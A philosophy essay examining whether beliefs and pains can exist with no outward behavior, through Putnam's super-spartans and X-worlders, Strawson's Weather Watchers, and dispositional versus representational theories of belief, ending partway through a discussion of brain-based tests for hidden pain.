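# Super-spartans, perfect pretenders and Weather Watchers: can there be belief that never shows in behavior?

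## Views that tie belief to behavior

In the philosophy of mind, a belief is the attitude someone has when they take something to be true. People believe that they have heads and that it is going to rain, for example, though at any given moment they are thinking about hardly any of what they believe. A number of philosophers have held behavior-based views of belief, on which how a person acts, or would act in different circumstances, determines what they believe. Critics have responded by imagining beings whose minds never show in their behavior. Much of the dispute is about whether such beings are possible and which theories their possibility would refute.

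What someone believes is a proposition, which is roughly whatever a sentence expresses. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006), the English "snow is white" and the German "Schnee ist weiss" express the same proposition. Suppose Ines believes that it is going to rain. A farmer may hope that it is, and a bride may dread it. These are different attitudes to the same proposition, and philosophers call them all propositional attitudes. In *Belief*, an overview for cognitive scientists, Mandelbaum and Ballarini (2025) distinguish belief by its role in action. Believing something typically disposes a person to act as if it were true, so Ines takes an umbrella. Hardly anyone denies that belief has this effect, but philosophers disagree about whether believing consists in being disposed to act this way or whether the disposition is only an outward sign of belief.

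A disposition is a tendency to respond in a certain way in certain circumstances, and a thing can have one without ever showing it. A sugar cube is soluble even if it never touches water. On the simplest analysis in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006), an object is disposed to do M in circumstances C if and only if it would do M if C came about. This analysis has well-known counterexamples. A fragile glass in thick packing would not break if struck, yet most people would still call it fragile; the packing masks the disposition. A styrofoam dish is not disposed to break when struck, but it would break if struck within earshot of someone who hates the noise styrofoam makes and tears up any dish that makes it. That person's interference mimics a disposition the dish lacks.

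Overt behavior is speech and bodily movement that others can observe. A handout for MIT's philosophy course *24.09 Minds and Machines* distinguishes physical behavior (Ines's arm goes up) from agential behavior (Ines raises her arm). Anyone who hopes to explain the mind through behavior has reason to prefer the physical description, because the agential one already implies that Ines does things on purpose.

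### Why behavior can seem to be enough

The appeal of these views is easiest to see with Rudolfo, an alien in a Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy example who settles into American life as a tax lawyer, football fan and Democratic Party activist. His behavior and behavioral dispositions are entirely normal by human standards, but nobody knows what is inside his head. It still seems natural to say that he believes a field goal is worth three points, and that he believes it is going to rain when he looks at the clouds and reaches for an umbrella. He may have no stored sentences in his head, or even no brain. If learning this would not make us stop attributing these beliefs to him, then having them seems to depend entirely on the pattern of what he does and would do.

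Ned Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, tells a similar story about Martians who trade with us, write for our journals and make films we enjoy. Psychologists from the two planets then compare notes and find that Martian and human minds work on quite different principles, as if two teams of engineers had solved the same problem in different ways. Block says that denying the Martians intelligence on that ground would be "crude human chauvinism". Although the example shows that minds may differ a great deal on the inside, Block is not a behaviorist. He argues that some inner workings would disqualify a system from being intelligent however well it behaved, for instance if it only looked up its replies in an enormous prepared list.

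Rudolfo's case is also of limited help to a behavior-based view because it supports, at most, the claim that the right behavior is sufficient for belief. It gives no reason to think that such behavior is necessary, and a creature that believes without behaving challenges the claim that it is.

### Three claims of decreasing ambition

The most ambitious claim, and the original form of logical behaviorism, is that talk about minds translates into talk about behavior. Hilary Putnam (1965), in *Brains and Behavior*, traced it to the positivist philosophers of Vienna around 1930, who took their model from mathematics. Logicians had shown how to replace talk of numbers with talk of sets, so that the number two becomes the set of all two-membered sets. The positivists hoped to replace talk of mental events with talk of actual and possible behavior in the same way. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's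 *Behaviorism* gives an example from Carl Hempel, one of the view's founders, in which "Paul has a toothache" is short for a list of behaviors, including weeping, making certain gestures, and answering "I have a toothache" when asked what the matter is. A list for Ines's belief that rain is coming might include saying "yes" when asked if it is, taking an umbrella and bringing in the washing.

Nobody completed such a translation, and in 1957 Roderick Chisholm gave a reason to think nobody could. Ines will take the umbrella only if she also believes it will keep the water off and doesn't want to get wet. Someone who likes getting wet can share her belief and leave the umbrella at home. The translator can add these conditions to the list, but they contain the words "believes" and "wants", which the translation was meant to replace. A later technique, which defines a whole network of mental states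 together, may avoid this circularity, but philosophers had largely lost interest in the translation project by the time they were widely discussing the technique.

Logical behaviorists had by then retreated to the weaker claim that statements about minds entail something about behavior because of what mental words mean. On this version, it may be that "Ines believes that it is going to rain" can't be translated into statements about behavior, but it still implies, for example, that she would normally tell you so if you asked. The word "normally" allows for exceptions, but not for a whole population in which the link between mind and behavior is missing.

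The third claim, which the MIT handout calls supervenient behaviorism, is that if two possible creatures differ in their mental states, they also differ in their behavioral dispositions. Two beings alike in all their behavioral dispositions must therefore have the same beliefs. This follows from the translation claim but does not imply it. Because it does not tie the belief that it is raining to any particular behavior, Chisholm's umbrella example does not count against it. *Spartans, strawmen, and symptoms*, a paper defending behaviorism, argues that most behaviorists only ever meant something of this kind. According to the paper, they thought that being in pain makes some discoverable difference to how a person is disposed to behave, not that everyone in pain must groan.

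A counterexample to one of these claims may therefore miss another. A man who never winces but would admit to his pain if asked is a counterexample to the claim that pain entails wincing, but not to the sameness claim, because a man without pain would answer differently. Refuting the sameness claim requires two individuals who would do and say the same things under any circumstances but differ in mind. The dispositions they share must also be ordinary ones. Ines's fingers might twitch if a surgeon probed a certain part of her brain, but counting that tendency as a behavioral disposition would include facts about her brain among the facts about her behavior.

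The MIT handout also says that such a story will be less convincing about beliefs than about pain, and leaves the reason as an exercise. A plausible answer is that pain has a feel, which seems to be there whatever the pain leads to. If we take away everything the rain belief would ever lead Ines to do, it is harder to point to what is left.

### Dispositions, interpretations, representations

Dispositionalists say that believing something is having certain dispositions, which in the traditional version are dispositions to outward behavior. If Ines believes it is going to rain, she would agree if someone said so, look surprised if the sky cleared, and count on rain in making her plans. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two difficult cases for this version, someone who has recently become paralyzed and a Muscovite in 1937 who thinks Stalin's purges are wrong but keeps quiet.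 A dispositionalist can reply that the first would fetch an umbrella if the paralysis healed and the second would speak up if the political climate changed, though it is hard to list every such condition. Demanding a complete list may be unfair, since even respectable laws of physics often hold only with other things equal. Liberal dispositionalists, Eric Schwitzgebel among them, also count private dispositions, such as feeling surprise, silently concluding that the picnic is off, or saying "rain" in inner speech. On their view, the Muscovite's unspoken disapproval helps make him a believer. But this gives up the aim of accounting for the mind in terms of what others can observe. A liberal dispositionalist can accept a believer who never does anything, so long as enough is going on inside, and to that extent no longer defends a behavior-based view.

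Interpretationists start from the position of someone trying to make sense of Ines. They hold that S believes that p if and only if the best interpretation of S, given the evidence base, includes the belief that p. Crediting Ines with the belief that it will rain and a wish to stay dry makes sense of the umbrella, the washing and the canceled picnic. For Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson, the two best-known interpretationists, there is no fact about her belief beyond what an ideal interpretation would include.

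How closely interpretationism ties belief to behavior depends on the evidence base, meaning the facts that an interpretation has to fit. Alex Byrne, in *Interpretivism*, imagines a walker who glimpses a rabbit in the grass, shows no sign of having seen it, and soon forgets it. For a moment the walker believed that there was a rabbit ahead. An interpreter who has only the walker's past behavior to go on will miss this belief. An interpreter who also has the walker's behavioral dispositions may detect it, because a walker who disliked rabbits and met a hunter just then would have reported the sighting. David Lewis took a third option and admitted all the physical facts, including those about the brain. Such a view is no longer based on behavior, since two people who behave alike may differ inside, and the best interpretations of them may differ too. The only thing the base must exclude is a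 list of the subject's beliefs, because it would leave the interpreter nothing to work out and make the definition empty.

Representationalists think that Ines's belief is an inner representation with the content that it is going to rain, which plays the right role in her thinking. Some take it to be a sentence in a language of thought, others something closer to a map. It must be available for drawing conclusions and working out how to get what she wants, not merely stored. On this view, the belief produces behavior together with her other beliefs and desires, so a belief that never shows is no mystery. Rudolfo is the awkward case for representationalists, because if nothing in him represents rain, he does not believe that it is going to rain, whatever he does with his umbrella. They may doubt that anything could behave so much like a human being without having representations. A dispositionalist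 can agree and still hold that representations matter only because they produce the pattern of behavior. This disagreement also affects which machines count as believers. Philosophers used to assume that thermostats and chess computers could have beliefs only on a strongly dispositional view. Mandelbaum and Ballarini note that large language models, if their representations are rich enough, might qualify on a wider range of theories.

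### How a belief can be missing from behavior

The paralyzed person and the Muscovite both have beliefs that others cannot see, but for different reasons. The paralyzed person cannot act on the belief. Those who tie belief to behavior have a fairly good reply, that the person would act if able to. The obstacle is a severed spinal cord or a dose of curare, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that either can be described without mentioning the mind. Block makes a related point by separating dispositions from capacities. A disposition links circumstances directly to responses, while a capacity may also depend on an internal condition, such as working nerves. The paralyzed person has lost the disposition to take an umbrella but kept the capacity. The Weather Watchers in Galen Strawson's thought experiment sense, believe and want, but are naturally incapable of any behavior. They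 are a harder case than the paralyzed person because they were never able to act, and they have no healthy state that "if able" could refer to.

The Muscovite who says nothing is suppressing a belief. Putnam's super-spartans feel pain and may calmly report it, but they suppress every other sign of it. The "if able" reply does not apply to them, because they hold back the behavior by an effort of will in the service of an ideal. A behavioral definition that made an exception for this effort would have to mention the mind again. A dispositionalist might instead compare the super-spartan to the glass in its packing and say that the disposition to wince is present but masked. The comparison is only partly apt, because packing is outside the glass and can be removed without altering it, whereas the super-spartan's resolve is part of the super-spartan. Some philosophers also deny that the packed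 glass is disposed to break when struck. They allow only that it is disposed to break when struck without the packing.

If the Muscovite goes to a rally and cheers, he hides his belief behind a pretense, and observers now have positive evidence for a belief he does not hold. His cheering is closer to the case of the styrofoam dish, which would break without being breakable. An ordinary hypocrite is usually honest somewhere, such as at the kitchen table, so his dispositions taken as a whole still reveal what he believes. A perfect pretender's overt behavior always fits a state of mind the pretender does not have. This casts doubt on the verdict about Rudolfo, since it suggests that even faultless behavior might not be sufficient for the state it seems to express. Putnam's most extreme characters, the X-worlders, combine suppression with pretense. They hold back every sign of pain, deny ever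 having had any, and pretend not to know the word.

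## Putnam's super-spartans and the X-world

Putnam read "Brains and Behavior" to a meeting of the American Association for the Advancement of Science in December 1961, and it appeared in print in 1965. By then logical behaviorists had retreated to the modest claim that statements about minds entail something about behavior, and Putnam argued against this claim. They explained their failure to translate statements about minds into statements about behavior by saying that mental words are more ambiguous than words for movements and noises, so nobody should expect an exact match. Putnam named Peter Strawson, Galen Strawson's father, as a philosopher who had held roughly this position in print, and noted that Strawson had since dropped the claim about entailment. Putnam thought the explanation was as mistaken as the claim, and he began his case with an example from medicine.

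### Pain and polio

A child can't inspect anyone else's pain, so nobody teaches the word "pain" by pointing to a sample, as one might teach "red." One can point only to winces, groans and cries of "ouch." A logical behaviorist concludes that the word stands for this cluster of responses. Putnam agreed that the cluster guides our use of the word, but he denied that the word stands for it and thought "pain" worked more like the name of a disease.

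Doctors recognized polio by its symptoms before anyone found the virus. After the discovery, they said that some patients who had every symptom but not the virus had never had polio. If "polio" had meant the symptoms, they would have contradicted themselves. Putnam thought a good dictionary would define polio as the disease normally responsible for some or all of those symptoms. Under that definition, doctors can discover that polio has one cause or several, and that a patient with none of the textbook symptoms has it.

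If the word "polio" changed its meaning when the virus was discovered, as a behaviorist might say, then a doctor who had earlier said "I believe a virus causes polio" was wrong, because some of what people then called polio had other causes. And a doctor who said of a patient with all the textbook symptoms, "this may not be polio," was talking nonsense. Doctors did say such things, and Putnam thought it perverse to call them mistaken to save a theory of meaning.

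Putnam took the same view of pain. Pain is the feeling that people normally express by wincing or saying "ouch", and it helps cause those responses, much as the damage done by the virus helps cause a patient's symptoms. Causes, he wrote, are "not logical constructions out of their effects." Replacing the number two with a set may lose nothing that matters to arithmetic, but replacing the virus with the fever leaves out what made the patient ill. He rejected the excuse about ambiguity for the same reason, since making our words for pain more precise would not turn them into words for behavior.

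This shows, at most, that pain is different from pain behavior. It could still be part of the meaning of "pain" that pain normally leads to such behavior, and the word "normally" in Putnam's own definition might seem to imply this. He answered by separating what must be true for people to have the word from what must be true for there to be pain. Suppose doctors identify multiple sclerosis by its usual symptoms, trace it to a virus, and then find that the virus has different effects at lower temperatures. They can now describe a colder world where multiple sclerosis never produces those usual symptoms. People in that world could have the disease, although they could not have introduced its name the way the doctors did. Similarly, people who explain "pain" by reference to wincing must sometimes have winced, but it doesn't follow that there can be pain only if someone has winced.

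Putnam admitted that the comparison has limits. A man can have polio without knowing it, but Putnam thought nobody could be in severe pain without knowing it. So if John speaks English and sincerely says he is in pain, he is. This link between pain and sincere speech doesn't help the behaviorist, because sincerity, like pain, is not a pattern of movements and noises. Putnam had a simpler explanation for the link. People can hallucinate a pink elephant but not a pain, because any state that a person can't tell apart from being in pain counts as being in pain.

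### Taking the behavior away

The course notes *Some objections to behaviorism* explain why imaginary people can count against behaviorism. If mental states just are patterns of behavior, the connection between the two should be necessary, so one coherent description of the state without the behavior is enough to refute the theory, even if no such case has ever occurred. Putnam built up his description in stages, each time removing something a behaviorist might rely on.

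Putnam began with the super-spartans, a community whose adults have trained themselves for years to suppress every involuntary sign of pain. They sometimes mention that they are in agony, but in a pleasant, even voice. They don't grit their teeth or sweat, so they don't even look as if they are holding something back. They dislike pain as much as anyone does, and they admit that behaving this way takes a great effort of will, but they think it important not to show pain.

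A behaviorist could reply that super-spartan children have not yet learned the code, and that it makes sense to speak of pain in the species as long as the young cry when they are hurt. Putnam doubted that we know what an untrained pain response would look like in a species very different from our own. We might check whether Martians avoid whatever had hurt them before, but creatures also avoid what disgusts, frightens or bores them. Putnam also changed the example so that the children no longer cry. He supposed that after millions of years, super-spartan children are born speaking the language, knowing the multiplication table, holding political opinions and sharing their parents' convictions about pain. They may want to cry out, but they always suppress this desire, which is not itself behavior.

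Putnam then imagines that one adult adopts our way of thinking and starts to groan and wince like anyone else. He reports that his pains are no worse than before his conversion, and perhaps a little milder now that he can express them. A behaviorist might take him as proof that the whole species had natural pain responses all along. Putnam replied that, on this reasoning, it would have been wrong to say that any of the others felt pain if this one man had never lived. That seems absurd, because his existence makes no difference to what they feel.

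This is a good argument against anyone who requires actual pain behavior somewhere in the species. It is less effective against someone who appeals to dispositions. They can say that every super-spartan would have winced after a conversion, even if none ever converted. But it is odd to identify pain with a disposition to wince after giving up one's ideals, and describing that disposition already involves talking about the mind.

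Putnam also altered the causes of pain by imagining a species that feels pain only in a magnetic field, though the field does its members no detectable harm. If they too became super-spartans, their pains would have neither the usual causes nor, apart from verbal reports, the usual effects. Some behaviorists had taken such reports to be the characteristic form of pain behavior. But they still had to explain what makes the sounds "I am in pain" a report of pain. The usual explanation was that children learn to say the words in place of crying, which cannot be true of super-spartan children because they never cry.

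In the last stage, the X-worlders have kept up the super-spartan discipline for so long that they no longer even mention pain. An X-worlder may think to himself that the pain is unbearable, that in another minute he will scream, and that he mustn't, because it would disgrace his whole family. But he looks at ease, and if someone asks him about pain, he pretends not to know the word or what it refers to.

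Putnam concluded that if this story contains no hidden contradiction, even the modest form of logical behaviorism is false. The statement that X has a pain does not by itself imply anything about X's behavior, not even about what X will normally or probably do. Putnam thought that pains do cause behavior, but only in combination with a person's beliefs, desires and ideals. If X is in pain, wants relief and sees no shame in asking for it, quite a lot may follow about what X will do. Putnam did not dispute that people in pain usually show it, but he denied that the meaning of the word "pain" guarantees this. The behaviorist's "normally" could allow for an occasional stoic among people who wince, but nobody in the X-world winces. This also rules out appealing to the rest of the population, as David Lewis later did to explain pain in someone on whom it has peculiar effects.

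The conclusion depends on the story's being coherent, and an essay from the Royal Institute of Philosophy contains an argument that gives one reason to doubt that it is. The essay applies the argument to zombies, imaginary beings that are physically just like us but have no conscious experience. According to the argument, a total pretense would be a way of life in its own right rather than a pretense. Someone could say the same of the X-worlders, who have kept up their act all their lives. The objection would be fair if the act were all there was to them, but Putnam gave them thoughts that conflict with it and a motive for putting it on. A man who is silently begging himself not to scream is hiding something, however long he has been doing it. A behaviorist may still complain that nobody could ever find out about such thoughts. Putnam answered that one could examine the X-worlders' brains.

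### From hidden pain to hidden belief

Putnam's X-world contains hidden beliefs as well as hidden pains. This matters because his stock example was pain, and a theory can be wrong about pain without being wrong about belief. Putnam says the X-worlders know that they have pains. On the usual assumption that people believe what they know, an X-worlder in agony believes that he is in agony. Yet he never says so or asks for help, and everything he does fits the belief that nothing is the matter with him. Putnam could not easily have left these hidden beliefs out. If nobody can be in severe pain without knowing it, then anyone who has a severe pain hidden from everyone else also has a hidden belief.

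The argument can therefore start from "X believes that he is in pain" instead of "X has a pain," and again nothing seems to follow about what X will do. But the new version may be persuasive partly because the old one is. We readily grant that the X-worlder believes he is in pain because we have already granted him the pain, which has a feel of its own. A belief about the weather isn't accompanied by any such feeling.

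Imagine Ines lives among people who think it disgraceful to take any notice of the weather. She sees the clouds and believes it is going to rain, yet she leaves the washing on the line and her umbrella in the hall. When a foreigner asks her about rain, she claims not to know the word, while thinking that the sheets will be soaked by noon. This story seems no less coherent than Putnam's, and it involves hardly any sensation.

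Ines has to do more to hide her belief than Putnam's X-worlders do to hide their pain. Pain has fairly few natural signs, and someone with enough self-control might learn to suppress each of them. The belief that it is going to rain is relevant to her clothes, her laundry, her travel plans and almost anything else she might do outdoors. To hide it, she has to work out what a person who expected a dry day would do, and then do that, even when it leaves her worse off. She leaves the umbrella behind partly because she believes it is going to rain and wants nobody to know she believes it. The X-worlder's belief that he is in pain likewise helps explain why he keeps his face carefully relaxed. Both beliefs affect behavior by making the believer look like someone who lacks them.

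### Some difference, if not a groan

*Spartans, strawmen, and symptoms* defends a behaviorism that requires only that pain make some discoverable difference to a person's behavioral dispositions. Putnam had already recognized the danger of attacking too simple a target. He remarked in 1957, as quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that the defects of an "admittedly oversimplified position" matter only so far as more sophisticated positions share them.

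The ordinary super-spartans are no problem for this kind of behaviorism, since they will admit to their pain. But the two sides cannot both be right about the X-worlders. "X is disposed to behave differently from someone who is not in pain" is a statement about behavior, though a very unspecific one. If it follows from "X has a pain," Putnam's conclusion is false, but it doesn't follow if the X-worlders are possible and hide their pain well enough.

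Putnam left open how well the X-worlders hide their pain. Suppose that a year of patient argument would convert any X-worlder, as something converted the man among the super-spartans. The convert would then say that he had often been in pain. A person who had never felt pain would have no such pain to report after hearing the same arguments. The two would therefore differ in how they would behave after a year of listening to certain sounds, which a behaviorist can describe without mentioning anyone's mind. On this version of the story, the X-worlder in pain has a disposition that the other person lacks.

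But this claim is much weaker than it sounds. What someone would do after a thorough change of outlook is often a poor guide to what he is disposed to do now. A gentle man might become brutal after a year in a brutal army, but that doesn't make him brutal today. The convert's case is better than the soldier's because he would be testifying about the past, but his testimony would depend on his memory and his new honesty as well as on the earlier pain. Putnam could also stipulate that nothing anyone said or did would break an X-worlder's silence, which would leave no difference in outward dispositions to discover. The behaviorist would then have to maintain that such resolve is impossible in principle, and it is hard to see what in the meaning of "pain" or "belief" would make it so.

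Even if the reply succeeds, it doesn't settle what pain and belief are. If pain always makes some difference to how people are disposed to behave, that may be because pain is an inner cause of the difference, as Putnam thought. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes how a behaviorist might retreat further, by defining mental states together instead of one by one and no longer requiring the definitions to reduce to bare motions and noises. Its article calls this version of behaviorism defensible but adds that many people find it too boring to bother with.

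### Sugar that never dissolves

Eric Schwitzgebel objects to Putnam on different grounds. He points out that dispositions appear only when nothing interferes, and that an intense desire to hide one's pain interferes. He imagines a planet with a single small patch of water, whose inhabitants are determined to keep it pure. They have invented membranes that close around an object the moment it enters the water, and beams of radiation that knock stray molecules back into place, so sugar cubes never dissolve there. Schwitzgebel argues that if the super-spartans showed that pain is not a disposition, the same reasoning would show that solubility is not one either, though solubility is as clear an example of a disposition as there is.

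The comparison shows that Putnam's "normally" is ambiguous. It can mean "in most cases," and in that sense sugar on the guarded planet doesn't normally dissolve in water and X-worlders in pain don't normally wince. It can also mean "when nothing interferes," and in that sense sugar normally dissolves even on a planet where it never has. Putnam's story is very effective against a behaviorist who means "in most cases," but one who means "when nothing interferes" can accept every detail of the story and still hold that pain normally leads to wincing.

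But that behaviorist must be able to say what counts as interference. A chemist can describe the membranes and the beams without using the word "soluble" or any word like it, but nobody can describe what holds back the X-worlder without mentioning his mind again. This is not a problem for someone who never hoped to explain the mind in terms of behavior.

The sugar example also helps Putnam in one respect. We are confident that the cubes on the guarded planet are soluble because they are made of the same stuff as ours, and its molecular structure would let water pull it apart if the membranes failed. Putnam could say that pain is related to wincing roughly as that structure is related to dissolving, since each produces its effect when nothing gets in the way. The comparison would then show that an effect can fail to appear while its usual cause is present, which was the point of the X-world.

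Schwitzgebel uses the planet to show that Putnam's argument fails, though he does not himself believe that pain is a disposition. He defends a dispositional account only of belief and other attitudes.

### Schwitzgebel's account of belief

Schwitzgebel (2002), in *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief*, compares having a belief with having a personality trait. Being hot-tempered seems to be nothing more than fitting a pattern that includes getting angry at small provocations and cooling off slowly after a fight. He calls such a pattern a dispositional stereotype, a cluster of dispositions that people are apt to associate with something. To believe that there is beer in the fridge is to fit the stereotype for that belief closely enough, and in the respects that matter in the context. Some of the dispositions are behavioral, such as going to the fridge when one wants a beer. Others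 are what he calls phenomenal, meaning that they concern conscious experience, such as feeling surprise if the fridge turns out to be empty. The rest are cognitive, such as being ready to conclude that there is beer in the house. No single disposition is necessary or sufficient for the belief.

Every item in the stereotype holds only if other things are equal. In one of Schwitzgebel's examples, a man called Joe is stingy with his beer, so he doesn't offer any to a thirsty guest or admit to having it. In another, a bomb will go off if Joe speaks. His silence is then no evidence of whether he believes there is beer in the fridge, and Schwitzgebel says he is excused from showing the disposition. But if Joe understands the question, doesn't want to lie and is under no pressure, and still denies having beer, he has no such excuse, and the natural conclusion is that he doesn't realize the beer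 is there.

The account also allows for people who fit a stereotype only in part. Schwitzgebel's Geraldine sincerely denies that her teenage son smokes marijuana and criticizes a friend whose daughter does. Yet she feels suspicious when her son slouches in late with bloodshot eyes, and in certain moods she would tell her therapist that he smokes. Schwitzgebel thinks that once we have described how she is disposed to act, feel and think, there is no further fact about what she really believes.

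Unlike Geraldine's, the X-worlder's thoughts and feelings are consistent. He says to himself that the pain is intolerable, dreads the next minute of it, and infers that a scream would bring shame on his relatives. On Schwitzgebel's account, he fits the inner part of the stereotype for believing that he is in pain about as well as anyone could, and his interest in hiding the pain excuses him from the outer, behavioral part. Schwitzgebel makes this reply briefly and extends it to Strawson's Weather Watchers, who are excused because they are incapable of acting. He adds that if such beings lacked the inner dispositions too, there would be no reason to regard them as believers.

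### Excuses and inner causes

A worry about this account is that "if nothing interferes" can protect any theory from refutation. Whenever a supposed believer fails to act, the dispositionalist can say that something must have got in the way. Schwitzgebel concedes that no firm rule separates an excused failure from a real mismatch, but he replies that the same is true of respectable generalizations. We accept that rivers erode the outside bank at a bend, even though nobody could list every exception, such as a frozen river, a bank made of something that doesn't erode, or a powerful fan set up to hold the water off.

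He does say that an excuse is plausible when the failure is confined to particular circumstances, so that we would see the usual pattern again if the circumstances changed. If the guest went home, for example, Joe would open a beer. This makes the appeal to interference less arbitrary, but it causes trouble in the X-world, where every member of the population fails to show pain, in all company, for a whole lifetime. Judging by outward behavior alone, we would have no reason to treat this failure as an exception, since there would be no pattern for it to break. It looks like an exception only because we know what the X-worlders are thinking and feeling. The reply therefore depends on their inner dispositions, because the appeal to interference is not enough without them.

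Moore and Botterill (2023), in *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes*, doubt that most beliefs have a usual pattern of behavior that something could interfere with. What people do because of a belief depends on everything else in their minds. Most of us would not drink from a cup we believed contained hemlock, but Socrates did. Philosophers' favorite examples, such as umbrellas and beer, come from a small class in which nearly everyone wants the same thing. Someone who believes that it is half past six in the morning may leap out of bed or go back to sleep, depending on whether there is a train to catch. The belief that Napoleon died on St. Helena has hardly any regular connection with what most people want. Believers are disposed to assert it when asked only if they want to be informative, and others may answer "What's it to you?" Moore and Botterill compare the dispositional approach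 to defining the distance between two places by travel time, with a different figure for each means of transport and limping treated as an exception.

Moore and Botterill's examples also make the X-worlders seem less unusual. Many people will die without ever acting on their belief about Napoleon, and this takes no special self-control. Schwitzgebel could answer that even this belief comes with inner dispositions, such as a disposition to feel surprised on reading in an encyclopedia that Napoleon died in Paris. Moore and Botterill don't deny that beliefs have such inner effects, but they object to the view that a belief consists in them.

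Moore and Botterill ask what the belief is in someone who departs from the stereotype, if having a belief is fitting a stereotype. An albino tiger lacks the typical coloring but still counts as a tiger because it has the underlying nature that gives other tigers theirs. Anyone who answers the same way about belief has to accept that the belief is an underlying state that produces the dispositions. The question is less damaging than Moore and Botterill suppose when a disposition merely fails to show. The sugar on the guarded planet keeps its solubility, and the X-worlder may likewise keep a disposition to cry out that his resolve prevents from showing. The question is more damaging when the disposition itself is missing. A person who would say nothing about Napoleon under any ordinary circumstances doesn't obviously have a blocked disposition to speak.

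Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's objection in *Against dispositionalism* (2017) is about causation. A glass doesn't break because of its fragility alone. Something has to hit it, and the structure of the glass then explains the breaking in detail. If dispositions to act and think also depend on something underneath, Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum see two candidates. One is the brain, described in neuroscientific terms, but nobody has found a kind of brain state that corresponds to each belief. The other is a set of mental representations, but if these are the causes, it is no longer clear in what sense the theory is dispositionalist. Schwitzgebel could avoid the choice by denying that beliefs cause anything. But he counts readiness to draw conclusions as part of believing, and drawing a conclusion seems to be a process in which some beliefs cause another.

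Before an X-worlder can hide his pain, he has to register it, work out what a scream would mean for his family, and keep his face still as a result. A list of his dispositions includes all this but doesn't explain how he does it. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum think that representations do explain it, and they cite an old experiment with playing cards. People told to make a pile of spades and clubs work much faster, and make fewer mistakes, than people told to make a pile of cards that are neither diamonds nor hearts. The two piles contain the same cards, so the difference seems to come from how people represent the task. A dispositionalist can say that the two groups have different dispositions, but can't so easily say why. The experiment also gives some support to the behaviorist in *Spartans, strawmen, and symptoms*, since even a difference in how people represent the same task affects their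 speed.

Schwitzgebel doesn't object to inner mechanisms as such. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum quote him as willing to identify believing with an underlying state, provided that the laws of nature never let that state occur without the right dispositions. But he rejects the idea that each belief corresponds to a stored representation with the same content. In *Dispositionalism, Yay! Representationalism, Boo!* (2023), he asks which representation is supposed to be responsible when someone acts. When Ines takes her umbrella, it might be the representation that it will rain, that it will rain this afternoon, that she will get wet on the way to work, or any number of near-duplicates that she might or might not have stored. He also thinks that representationalists have trouble with beliefs that form or fade gradually. These are reasonable objections to the view that beliefs are stored as separate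 items, but they don't show that an X-worlder could conceal his pain without an inner state that carries the information that he is in pain.

They also do not restore a behavior-based view. Schwitzgebel says he has no behaviorist agenda, and he grants Chisholm's point that behavioral dispositions alone can never give the full conditions for having a belief. In *Why Behaviorism and Anti-Representationalism Are Untenable*, Schlosser (2020) describes a similar concession that behaviorists could make. They can avoid defining mental states in a circle by using a technique borrowed from rival theories, but only if the definitions may refer to the inner causes that underlie behavioral dispositions. In each case, the theory becomes more defensible by including something besides behavior. Suppose two X-worlders have the same outward dispositions and the same unbreakable resolve, but only one is silently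 counting the seconds until the pain stops. Schwitzgebel can say that they differ in what they believe, but only because of what goes on inside them.

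## How hidden pain in the X-world could be found out

Nobody watching these two X-worlders could tell which of them was in pain. Putnam expected logical behaviorists to object that if no observation could distinguish people who hide all their pain from people who have none, the story can't be tested and so makes no real claim, however sensible it sounds.

Philosophers who dismissed untestable claims as nonsense liked to compare the X-world to the supposition that everything doubled in size at midnight. Nobody could notice the change, they thought, because rulers would have doubled too. Putnam called this a terrible example, because people would notice. If light kept its old speed, it would take twice as long to cross a room, and the next morning physicists would measure it traveling at half its former speed. After thirty years of talk about claims that are secretly absurd, he wrote, philosophers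 had no convincing example of one and no way to detect one except to call whatever is untestable nonsense. He believed that untestable claims could make sense, but his case didn't depend on that. The X-worlders' pain is hidden only from people who observe their behavior, and an investigator could still examine their brains.

The positivists of Vienna could hardly have objected to physiological tests for hidden pain. Crawford, in *The Myth of Logical Behaviourism and the Origins of the Identity Theory*, points out that Hempel's tests for Paul's toothache included Paul's blood pressure and processes in his central nervous system, as well as his weeping and gestures. Rudolf Carnap, another leading positivist, remarked in 1938 that a person with strong self-control might suppress the outward signs of anger, and he left room for a physiological test. If Crawford is right, only someone who accepts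 no evidence except overt behavior can object that the X-world is untestable.

### Brain spikes and people who feel no pain

Putnam first considered a test that he thought far too simple. Suppose that whenever ordinary people feel pain, instruments detect a characteristic spike of electrical activity in their brains. Finding the same spikes in X-worlders would not be enough to show that they feel pain too. The correlation comes from people who admit to their pain, and X-worlders are so unusual that it may not hold for them.

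An experiment shows how such a test can go wrong. Several brain regions, including the thalamus, the insula and the anterior cingulate cortex, respond so reliably to painful stimuli that researchers call them the "pain matrix." *The "Pain Matrix" in Pain-Free Individuals* (Salomons, Iannetti and colleagues, 2016) reports brain scans of two people born unable to feel pain because of a rare mutation. The researchers pressed a fine-tipped probe against the back of each participant's hand 24 times. The two felt it about as strongly as four ordinary volunteers did, but only the volunteers found it painful. The pain matrix still responded normally in the two pain-free people, so an investigator who took that response as proof of pain would have wrongly concluded that they were hiding it.

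Two people are a small sample, and the neuroscientist Tor Wager complained in Scientific American's *The Battle over Pain in the Brain* that the study had not isolated the part of the activity related to pain in the ordinary volunteers. He thinks that finer patterns within these regions may be specific to pain even if the regions are not. *Preserved emotional awareness of pain in a patient with extensive bilateral damage* describes the opposite case, someone who had lost much of the insula, the anterior cingulate and the amygdala but still felt pain and showed it. A finer pattern might well be a better spike. But researchers would still have found the correlation in people who report their pain, so the behaviorist could repeat the objection.

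### V-waves and the cadmium in the sun

Putnam next imagined that scientists discover a new kind of wave, which he called V-waves, coming from human brains. A fairly simple scheme decodes V-waves into English sentences that match what people are thinking. The scientists then apply the scheme to the V-waves of X-worlders and again get coherent sentences, presumably about unbearable pain and the family's honor.

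A spike is a momentary surge that could have almost any cause. With a long run of coherent English, the scientists can dismiss chance at once, and the only explanation that seems likely is that the waves carry the X-worlders' thoughts, as they carry ours. *Two Kinds of Mental Privacy* similarly distinguishes correlating brain data with features of a person, such as fatigue, from decoding what the person is thinking.

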